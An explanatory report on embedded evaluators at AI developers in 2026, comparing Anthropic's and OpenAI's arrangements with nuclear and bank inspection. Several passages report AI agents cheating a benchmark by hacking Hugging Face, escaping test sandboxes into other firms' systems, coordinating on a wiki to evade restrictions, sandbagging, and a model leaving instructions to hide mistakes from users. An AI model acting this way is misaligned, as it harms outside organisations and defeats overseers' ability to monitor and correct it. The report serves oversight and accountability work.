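# Embedded Inspectors at AI Developers: Continuous Presence, Sampling and the Review of Changes

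## What embedded inspection is and why AI developers began to accept it

Embedded inspection is oversight by outsiders who work inside the company they oversee. At a developer of artificial intelligence (AI), these outsiders have access to staff, internal systems and unreleased models. Some are embedded evaluators, who come from a nonprofit or a private firm and stay for weeks or longer. Others are resident inspectors, whom a government assigns permanently to one site or company. Nuclear plants and large banks have long had resident inspectors. In September 2026, two leading AI developers voluntarily accepted embedded evaluators. They were Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

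### How it differs from other checks

Most outside scrutiny of AI models has been testing before release. The developer gives a specialist group access to a nearly finished model, and the group puts questions and scenarios to it and reports how it responded. Outside groups often get only 10 to 14 days' notice, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the model Astra and got four; under a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. More time would help, but the group would still be examining one model at one stage and would see little of how it was developed.

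In a periodic audit, auditors arrive on a set date, compare the company's procedures and records with a standard, and leave. Embedded evaluators stay on and can follow whatever comes up. Auditors may have deep access without being embedded. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed sensitive internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its researchers to estimate how fast the company's development was accelerating. The project addressed only that question and ended in a report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, described the project as separate from the embedded evaluators.

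Document review is cheaper than either, but the reader cannot see what the company left out. Anthropic publishes model cards and risk reports that run to hundreds of pages, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, picked out that line as the most telling in Amodei's essay on the subject.

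Remote supervision comes closest to embedding. A remote supervisor can work continuously, receiving weekly data, demanding documents and questioning staff by video. The main loss is unplanned contact, such as a remark after a meeting. Anthropic emphasizes this kind of contact in its description of embedded work, relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, in which evaluators watch models take shape in training, follow the decisions that govern them, and talk to employees directly.

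### How a model is made, and where risk arises

A large model begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of documents. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Further training turns the network into an assistant, or into an agent that can carry out long tasks with software tools. In much of this later training, the model attempts tasks inside a training environment, such as a copy of a software project with a bug, and a grader (usually a program or another model) scores each attempt. Training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Engineers call the record of one attempt a rollout. They also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

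The grader deserves attention because training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the developers intended it. If a model can get full marks by deleting the failing test, training will teach it to delete tests. Editing a few lines of one environment can therefore change how the finished model behaves without anyone outside the team hearing of the edit.

Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that developers repeatedly test and fix a model before deciding to release it. Meanwhile, the company's staff use the model, often to write code and run experiments for its successor. After the release, engineers keep adjusting safeguards and monitoring, and the next training run may already be under way.

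So a release is one date in a continuous process, and the serious incidents of summer 2026 were not tied to one. OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Claude models got out of test environments that should have kept them offline and entered the real systems of other organisations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, which recounts both cases, reports that OpenAI found its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. That is reassuring for customers, but it also suggests that a tester with only the public product would probably have missed the problem.

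### What happens, what the inspector knows, what the inspector reviews

Suppose an embedded evaluator attends a Tuesday meeting where a team announces a change to a training environment for coding. From Thursday, the grader will only run the project's tests instead of assessing the model's whole answer. The evaluator now knows about the change but hasn't reviewed it. To review it, she would have to read the new grader's code, compare rollouts from before and after the change, and work out whether a model could now score well by tampering with the tests. That might take her two days, and the meeting had nine other items. She doesn't know that another team has loosened a filter in the monitoring system, because that team hasn't told anyone.

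The example separates three quantities. Let *H* be the number of changes in a month that could affect risk, whether to a model, a training run, a safeguard, a monitoring system or an internal rule. Let *K* be the number the evaluator knows of and *R* the number she has examined closely enough to judge. Her coverage, the share of all relevant changes that she has reviewed, is then

*R*/*H* = (*K*/*H*) × (*R*/*K*).

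Suppose a developer makes 200 changes, and the inspector knows about 120 of them and reviews 12. She is aware of 60% of the changes and reviews 10% of those, so her coverage is 6%. A desk and invitations to meetings raise the share of changes she knows about. The share of those she reviews depends on her hours, skill and tools, and can fall as she receives more information. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Employee-level access means employee-level volume." Krell sells security services and was giving an opinion, but the arithmetic supports his point. This measure of coverage is crude because it counts every change equally, and twelve well-chosen changes may carry most of the risk.

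The timing of a review also matters. If the new grader goes live on Thursday and the evaluator finishes reviewing it the following Wednesday, the model has had six days to learn from it. Because an evaluator can be on site every day and still review changes too late, it makes sense to reserve the term "continuous oversight" for arrangements in which someone examines consequential activity soon enough to affect it.

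### How the idea reached the laboratories

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers later found OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it as a message board to swap tips on evading restrictions. The episode showed how much outsiders depended on a company's willingness to tell them what had happened. Anthropic disclosed a further case in September, after the July cases in which Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. That month an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

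On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though he did not ask for a halt to training. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned with its developers' intentions, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He offered no calculation with this forecast. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

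Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to accepting the evaluators, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other companies. An outside team (he named METR as an example) would get "ongoing, employee-like access". It would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training pipelines and processes as well as finished models. Nolan reports that the evaluators would be there permanently, would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and could publish without the company's editorial control. Amodei's offer also included desks, access badges and company laptops, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

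The evaluators come first in the plan because the other steps depend on them. An agreement to slow down does little if no signatory can tell whether the others are complying, and Amodei called embedding the key step for making such commitments verifiable. He pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In a passage that appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that the evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. He also wanted voluntary standards alongside legislation, which he thought would be too slow to wait for.

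This was a shift of emphasis for Amodei. Earlier in 2026 he had called for mandatory third-party tests modeled on aviation, where an aircraft must pass inspection before it enters service, with a government agency able to block a dangerous model (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*). The principles for legislation he outlined in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), still included testing, alongside embedded evaluators.

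OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the September essay the day it appeared. In a post that Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reproduces in full, he called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and added that "we will do the same", but he gave no terms. Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-level access in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomed these agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's pledge.

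Anthropic's stated aim in inviting embedded inspectors is to narrow the gap between what it knows about its models and what outside evaluators know, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but he observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. A company about to face investors and alarmed lawmakers benefits from a visible outside check even if its leaders also believe in it, so the sincerity of the offer is weak evidence of how well the check will work.

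### The case for dedicated, continuous supervision

The argument for close supervision is older than these pledges. Peter Wills made it in a 2025 paper on the regulatory supervision of frontier AI developers, and Michael Bennett extended it in a shorter essay. Both use "supervision" to mean that a government supervisor has the right to demand almost any information the company holds, and discretion over what to ask for and how to act on the answer. Wills would let the supervisor prohibit, delay, modify or reverse the deployment of a model. Bennett adds that supervision should be continuous, with frequent light monitoring and occasional deep examinations. He also wants dedicated staff who concentrate on one company and come to know it well.

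Three of their reasons concern why this would be worth having:

- **Gaming.** A company that knows exactly what it must report can optimise for the report. It is much harder to prepare for a supervisor who may ask for anything. Bennett admits that he does not know what makes one industry more prone to gaming than another, though the money in AI gives grounds for worry.
- **Complexity.** Large banks are so opaque that a regulator needs full-time staff simply to keep up with each one. AI developers are also large companies, and their own engineers understand the technology only in part.
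- **Speed.** Checks around a product launch suit industries where little changes afterwards. Banks can fail on no schedule at all. Bennett expects the gravest AI risks to arise during development, when a company sets its most advanced models to work on AI research, and the incidents of summer 2026 fit at least the broader claim that trouble can start before a release.

The other two reasons concern cost. Dedicated supervision is expensive, so it is justified only when the possible harm is very large and there are few companies to supervise. Bennett takes the first condition as given for AI. For the second, he counts 54 nuclear power plants in the United States, eight bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve's fullest form of supervision, and between three and six American companies at the AI frontier.

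Bennett acknowledges a weakness in reasoning from precedent. Nuclear plants may have resident inspectors because accidents frighten the public, not because anyone showed that residence was the best arrangement. There is also no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is, whereas nuclear regulators can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to be damaged and bank supervisors have standard measures of possible loss. Bennett takes this as a reason to prefer flexible supervisors over fixed rules. That seems right, but without an agreed measure, an inspector could see everything about a training run and still be unable to say whether the resulting model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test.

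The companies have also accepted less than Wills and Bennett asked for. Amodei's September plan calls for inspectors to verify, report and help assess, but it does not include the power to stop a training run.

Bennett regards physical residence as optional. Inspectors are stationed at nuclear plants because the hazards there are physical, involving pumps, valves and people at controls. Almost everything a bank supervisor needs can be sent over a network, so practice varies. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency tends to station staff permanently in banks, while British regulators tend not to. Bennett expects AI to resemble finance, but he would hold deep examinations of a model's internal workings at the company's offices so that there is no second copy of the model to steal.

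He may undervalue sharing an office a little. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, and that is easier when people work in the same place. But evasion, one of the problems Bennett discusses, remains possible whether or not inspectors work on site. Even a team of dozens could not read everything a large company produces, so supervisors rely on the company to sort and summarise its own material, and the company can hide things in the process. Bennett replies that every other kind of regulation is easier to evade than this one.

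## Access, staffing and scope of the embedded teams of 2026

What an embedded evaluator can find out depends first on which materials the developer lets her open. We can compare these materials using the altered grader from the earlier example, which runs only a project's tests and may therefore reward a model for tampering with them.

### What each kind of material can show

The most basic material is the model's output. The evaluator gives the finished model coding tasks and looks for tampering. Any tampering she sees confirms the problem, but if she sees none, the model may either lack the habit or just not have shown it in the tasks she chose.

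A model's chain of thought is the raw reasoning text it writes before it answers. Reading this text can help inspectors tell whether the model has recognised a test, because models sometimes write that a task looks like one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that access to the chain of thought let outside groups identify sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms because it has recognised a test. This method works only as long as models write out their actual reasoning.

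With checkpoints, the evaluator can find out when a problem began by giving the same tasks to a copy of the model saved before the grader changed and to one saved a week later. Rollouts from training show what the grader rewarded. If she finds attempts in which the model deleted a failing test and got full marks, she knows what caused the problem. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, had left instructions for later versions to hide mistakes from users. The Geek is a minor outlet and gives little detail, but training records would matter in such a case because someone testing only the released product could at best have noticed the hidden mistakes, without learning where the behavior came from.

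By reading source code, an evaluator can find a loophole before any model does. For example, the new grader's code would show that it never checks whether the test files are intact. Training data shows what the developer trained the model on. Neither shows what happened when the code ran, so the evaluator would still want the rollouts.

Monitoring records cover models used inside the company and show what the monitoring system flagged and how staff responded. They are weak evidence about what the system missed, and an evaluator who sees only flagged cases can't estimate the number of missed ones.

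Internal messages, meetings and interviews can reveal things the evaluator would never have thought to request. In the earlier example, another team had loosened a monitoring filter without announcing it. A message between two engineers might reveal that change, but testing the coding model would not. Interviews can also reveal why a team made a decision and who objected. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and spoken answers from key employees, and it tried to mark the conclusions that depended on this unpublished evidence. Interviews are less useful if the company picks the employees, since it may not choose the engineer who objected.

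Evaluators cannot answer some questions by examining the model, even with unlimited access to it. For example, if a company claims that it paused a training run until a safeguard was ready, an evaluator can check the claim against run logs, messages and people's recollections.

### Access levels and assurance levels

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to define it in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They consider access to the model, information about it, and time to work separately, then combine them into three levels of access.

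- **AL1** combines black-box access with minimal information. Evaluators can put questions to the model and read its outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.
- **AL2** combines grey-box access with substantial information. Evaluators can also see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. It might suit a release that brings a significant jump in capability.
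- **AL3** combines white-box access with comprehensive information. Evaluators can examine activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) and gradients (which show how changes inside the network would alter its output), and can train the model further themselves. It might suit a step change in capability, or a case in which the decision to deploy depends on the result.

Moving up the levels should reduce false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous capability. For example, a safety filter can hide what a model can do, so testers learn more from a version without the filter. Charnock and colleagues argue that extra time and context also reduce false positives, because evaluators can rerun a surprising test before reporting it. Outside evaluators who know how the developer tested the model can also examine areas the developer didn't test.

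This scheme's time bands show how far practice moved in 2026. They range from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The shortest stated term among OpenAI's November agreements is six weeks, or about 30 business days.

Charnock and colleagues designed their levels for testing what a model can do, so the levels barely cover access to the company around it, and an evaluator could have AL3 access without ever meeting an engineer. Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), grade how much confidence an audit justifies. Their assurance levels run from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems within a fixed time, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. A month of full white-box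 access to a model the company picked might therefore support only modest assurance. The arrangements of 2026 all seem well short of AAL-4, because the evaluators rely at least partly on the company to tell them honestly what exists and where to find it.

### Anthropic: one team with broad access

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company argues that the public cannot see everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It says outside evaluators can see this material on the public's behalf and publish their evidence and conclusions.

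The team has six METR employees, with company laptops and office space. Their access to internal systems is roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This description is more useful than "employee-like", since many employees of a large company see only their own part of it, while risk assessors need to look across teams.

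Reports differ on whether the team can see customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. CNA lists all three as off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, instead lists them as material that Anthropic may remove from METR's publications, as does an earlier CNA report. Withholding the architecture from publication would deprive readers of detail, but withholding it from METR would leave the assessment itself incomplete. For example, a new design that let a model do more of its reasoning in activations and less in readable text would be a trade secret, and it would also weaken every safeguard that relies on reading the model's reasoning. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters, whose report CNA carries, that such overlap between intellectual property and risk was a main source of dispute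 with the laboratories.

METR is so far the only group with this degree of access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions. METR is in the third tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

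The consulting firm Accenture has a less settled role. Anthropic announced the partnership on 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Accenture's tasks as evaluating models, red-teaming them (deliberately trying to make them misbehave), assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. These tasks mostly concern models, whereas Anthropic's general description of an embedded evaluator's job also covers the company's decisions and commitments.

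The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The article also reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's part directly, whereas Anthropic discussed METR's participation on the basis that METR would use its own funds. In October, however, Anthropic described all its partnerships other than METR's as at an early stage, with more limited access. Accenture, the partner with the largest budget, therefore had less access than the six-person team from METR, a nonprofit. That could change as the partnership develops, but for now the size of the investment is a poor indication of how much inspection is taking place.

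### OpenAI: four teams with separate questions

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. It chose four organisations and gave each its own question. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a blog post in which the company promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Each assessor's access depends on the evaluation it is carrying out.

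Apollo Research will look for subversion, meaning covert attempts by a model to work against its developers' intentions. Six people will work on this for four months. thezvi reproduces the four claims that they will test:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
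4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

These claims need different evidence. Apollo can investigate the first through training data, checkpoints and records of how staff intervened in training, and the second through its own experiments. The third is the hardest, because it claims that something never happened anywhere in the company's use of its models. OpenAI's list of materials for the first stage includes its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. If Apollo had to rely on the flagged cases, it would miss any subversion that the monitors had missed. The fourth claim is therefore important to the third, because Apollo has to know how well the monitors work before it can interpret a lack of flagged cases.

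Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions that it and OpenAI have agreed on, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, each listing the questions it could not assess.

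METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (reinforcement learning is training on graded tasks). METR will look for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample the run's checkpoints, its rollouts from training and evaluation, and its monitoring records. Within those limits, METR sets the priorities and can use what it finds in one search to design the next.

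The agreement nevertheless fixes METR's sampling frame, the list of items from which it can draw. The sample may include a problem from this run but cannot include one that arose only in a different run, however carefully METR works. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as its example. There is preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, but its scope is not settled.

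Transluce will assess whether the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training are good enough and broad enough. The engagement lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow this engagement with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results inform decisions to release a model.

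Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will monitor and debug training runs from the inside, which requires at least grey-box access. They will publish some findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to make improvements. thezvi compared this to contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to engineering help than to inspection.

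The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the agreements at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Staffing | Six people | Six from Apollo Research |
| Duration | Amodei's September essay promised "ongoing" access | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, with about eight more planned |
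| Question | Risks, incidents and company practices in general | A separate agreed question for each assessor |
| Materials | Systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models and records that bear on each question |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with a colleague | Apollo may speak freely only to approved employees; no assessor has Slack |
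| Grounds for withholding | Customer data, legal privilege and architecture, though reports differ on whether this limits access or only publication | For Apollo: security, intellectual property and technical difficulty |

### Whether OpenAI's pilots amount to employee-level access

Critics said the November agreements fell well short of Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked listeners to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

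Apollo's account of the rules supports much of this. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can request formal statements about things they have learned informally. Those provisions help an assessor who knows whom to ask, but not an engineer who wants to raise a concern without her managers finding out.

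Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise, and thezvi quotes them at length. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the conversation was happening at all, given the public commitment. The three are not neutral witnesses, since they are in a dispute with the company, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and had seen how OpenAI dealt with outsiders. The published terms also fit their description.

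thezvi's most important criticism concerns the purpose of the work. None of the four assessments asks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's description of an embedded evaluator. Transluce's planned work on release decisions would come close, but it isn't due until 2027. Apollo's fourth claim tests a safeguard without asking whether staff use it as the company's rules require.

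OpenAI's approach has some advantages. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use, and the lists of materials support her description. METR will see training rollouts from the company's largest run, which is far more than outside testers usually get. Agreed questions also let readers check whether the assessors answered what they were asked. Apollo must reach a conclusion on four stated claims or explain why it couldn't. A team with a general invitation to look around might spend months on unimportant matters, and an outsider would struggle to tell.

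Still, access to answer an agreed question is narrower than employee-like access. Employees can follow a problem into another team's work and ask colleagues about it, which OpenAI's assessors mostly can't do. The November terms are closer to the older policy that OpenAI had explained a year earlier, under which outside testers got access to public or nearly finished models by default and deeper access when an evaluation required it. The new agreements give much deeper access, but still only as much as an evaluation needs. They may satisfy the White House accord of September 2026, in which OpenAI agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls, but they don't meet the standard Altman described on 12 September.

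OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic had also said in September that there were no standards. This lack explains why the first agreements would be cautious, but it is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic could offer one team so much more a month earlier.

### The security objection

The best argument for narrow access is security. Someone who can examine a model closely can learn how to misuse or copy it. Charnock and colleagues give several examples. An evaluator who can study a safety filter learns how to get past it, and a leak would give attackers that knowledge. Even the word probabilities a model returns can let an outsider work out details such as the model's size. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

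AI companies also fear that evaluators working inside their offices could carry proprietary information to competitors, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Accenture will work with other developers in a similar capacity, according to ITPro. Information could leak even if everyone acts in good faith, because a person who knows that a method failed at one company will find it hard to forget this when a second company proposes to try it.

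Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. But a nonprofit that holds unpublished findings about several leading developers is a more valuable target than any one of them, and may also be less well defended.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries. They suggest accounts that expire, logs of every file an evaluator opens, confidentiality agreements, escorts, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. Evaluators can also run tests through a controlled interface without holding a copy of the model. The embedded arrangements already use some of these methods. METR's staff at Anthropic work on company laptops, and during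 a pilot at OpenAI in the summer the evaluators' devices never left the building.

Another standard measure is least privilege, which means giving people only the information their role requires. This is the principled argument for OpenAI's agreed scopes. It suits tasks that are known in advance, such as Transluce's, which requires seeing a set of tests to assess it but gives Transluce little need for the company's plans for new chips. But it works badly for someone looking for problems that nobody has yet identified, as the summer's incidents once were, because she can't say beforehand which records she will need.

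The security objection supports some restrictions better than others. It clearly supports company hardware, logging and a ban on taking models away. It gives some support to keeping assessors out of Slack entirely, since Slack mixes safety discussions with legal advice, personal matters and unrelated secrets, but giving them a searchable set of safety channels would address much of that concern. The approved list of employees is harder to justify on security grounds, because Apollo's staff may already read source code and training data, which would be worth more to a rival than most conversations. The list helps the company keep control over what its employees tell outsiders, and that control is part of what embedded evaluation should test.

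Access also takes up the developer's staff time. Someone has to set up accounts, find documents and answer questions, and the people best able to do so are often the busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison for each evaluation. That would spare researchers some interruptions, but it would also route the evaluators' questions through one person appointed by the company.

### Other developers and the first reports

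No other leading developer had matched Anthropic's arrangement by the autumn of 2026. Google and Meta had, however, joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for the four-week assessment. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI later signed the White House accord, promising some form of independent assessment. The accord asks for outside auditors or evaluators but does not require companies to let them work on site.

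Embedding also had a small precedent at Anthropic. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

The larger teams have not yet shown comparable results. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings (20 October) and on automated research and development (5 November). These reviews are poor evidence of what the new access adds, because METR describes both as external reviews, as it did its reviews of earlier risk reports, and both assess material that Anthropic wrote before the embedded team's access became public. Even the start date of Apollo's four months at OpenAI was unknown when The Geek reported on the agreement.

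### How far six people can go

Apollo's team and METR's team at Anthropic each have six people, but METR's remit is much broader. It covers the risks, incidents and practices of an entire company, while Apollo's team has about 24 person-months for four claims.

The example of the altered grader allows a rough estimate. Six people working 20 days a month have 120 working days between them. If reviewing one change takes two days and the team does nothing else, it can review 60 changes a month, or 30% of the 200 relevant changes at the imaginary developer. But the team also has to attend meetings, interview staff, run its own experiments and write reports. If those take two-thirds of its time, it reviews 20 changes, or 10%. The figures are invented, and a good team would choose the changes that matter most, but they show that wider access would not raise coverage much once the team's hours had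 run out.

Jacob Krell, the security consultant who warned about the volume of material, said in Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and he wanted Anthropic to add evaluators as its models became more capable. He also used Anthropic's own comparison with bank supervision against the company, pointing out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of established procedure.

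## How resident inspectors and bank examiners spend their time

Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners also lack the time to review everything. Their agencies have spent decades working out how to divide the time they have. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have described their approaches in detail.

### A resident inspector's day

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. Part of their job is to know what is going on at the plant, which the agency calls "plant status" and keeps separate from inspection. The current version of the NRC's inspection manual chapter on this work, *Plant Status* (2026), took effect on 1 July 2026.

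In the control room, the inspector looks for equipment in an unexpected position, readings that don't fit the plant's operating state, and active alarms. She talks to the operators if they are free, and notes the main jobs on the day's schedule. If a reading is drifting the wrong way, she checks whether the company knows. Several times a week she reads the control room logs, the lists of equipment out of service, and the orders left for the night shift, and compares them with what she saw on the panels.

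A resident inspector attends some of the company's routine meetings, such as the shift handover and the meeting that plans the day's work. She uses them to find out which activities carry the most risk, so that she can inspect those.

On walks through the plant, a resident inspector looks for corrosion, leaks, fire hazards, unauthorised modifications and signs of fatigue among the staff. The NRC wants her to concentrate on areas she hasn't entered during other inspections, and to ask the company about areas that are normally closed, such as underground vaults, because she may not know they exist. She can also accompany an operator on rounds, which may reveal faults and workarounds that nobody has written down.

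Every plant has a system in which staff record problems and track the repairs. The residents are supposed to screen every entry, reading enough to decide which ones to follow up. This is the closest their routine comes to complete coverage, but it covers only what the company records. The NRC therefore has inspectors compare the problems they find themselves with those in the system. If an inspector keeps finding leaks that nobody has recorded, the record is incomplete, and a lack of serious entries is weaker evidence that the plant is in good condition.

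The NRC estimates that all this takes an average of 754 hours a year at a site with one reactor, 804 at a site with two and 1,114 at a site with three. At a two-reactor site, that is about three hours per working day for the whole resident team.

Under the manual, an inspector should switch from plant status work to a formal inspection procedure once she starts to evaluate a possible problem, or if gathering information on a single issue will take more than about half an hour. Inspectors don't have to document plant status work in their inspection reports, so readers can't tell how many things the residents glanced at and thought were fine.

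### Baseline inspections and specialist visits

The formal procedures make up the baseline inspection programme, which the NRC carries out at every plant, whatever its record. NRC staff reviewed the whole programme in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Each procedure covers one subject and usually sets a range for the number of samples (the areas, jobs or tests that inspectors examine). The range for fire protection was 16 to 24 samples before the staff recommended lowering it to 12 to 20. The range for the risk assessments that a plant makes before maintenance is 12 to 22. The residents carry out many of these inspections themselves.

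Specialists from the NRC's regional offices do the rest, alone or in teams. Engineering has taken the most time. Over four years, each site had one comprehensive engineering inspection of 490 hours and three narrower ones of 210 hours each. That averages 280 hours a year, about a quarter of all the hours for reactor safety inspection. Other specialists came to examine radiation protection, security and emergency preparedness.

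The baseline programme took 2,012 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site, about as many hours as one person works full time in a year. When the programme began in 2000, it took 2,165.

The review also contains some evidence on which kind of inspection finds serious problems. The procedure for checking how well a company identifies and fixes its own faults produced 972 findings over ten years, more than any other. The NRC rated 12 of them White, one step above the lowest grade of significance, and none of the 12 came from the large team inspection held every two years. The staff concluded that residents and regional inspectors were more likely to find significant problems during daily inspections and follow-up of selected issues. This supports the case for regular contact with a site, although 12 is a small number and the staff were using the result to justify abolishing the team inspection.

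### The cuts of 2026

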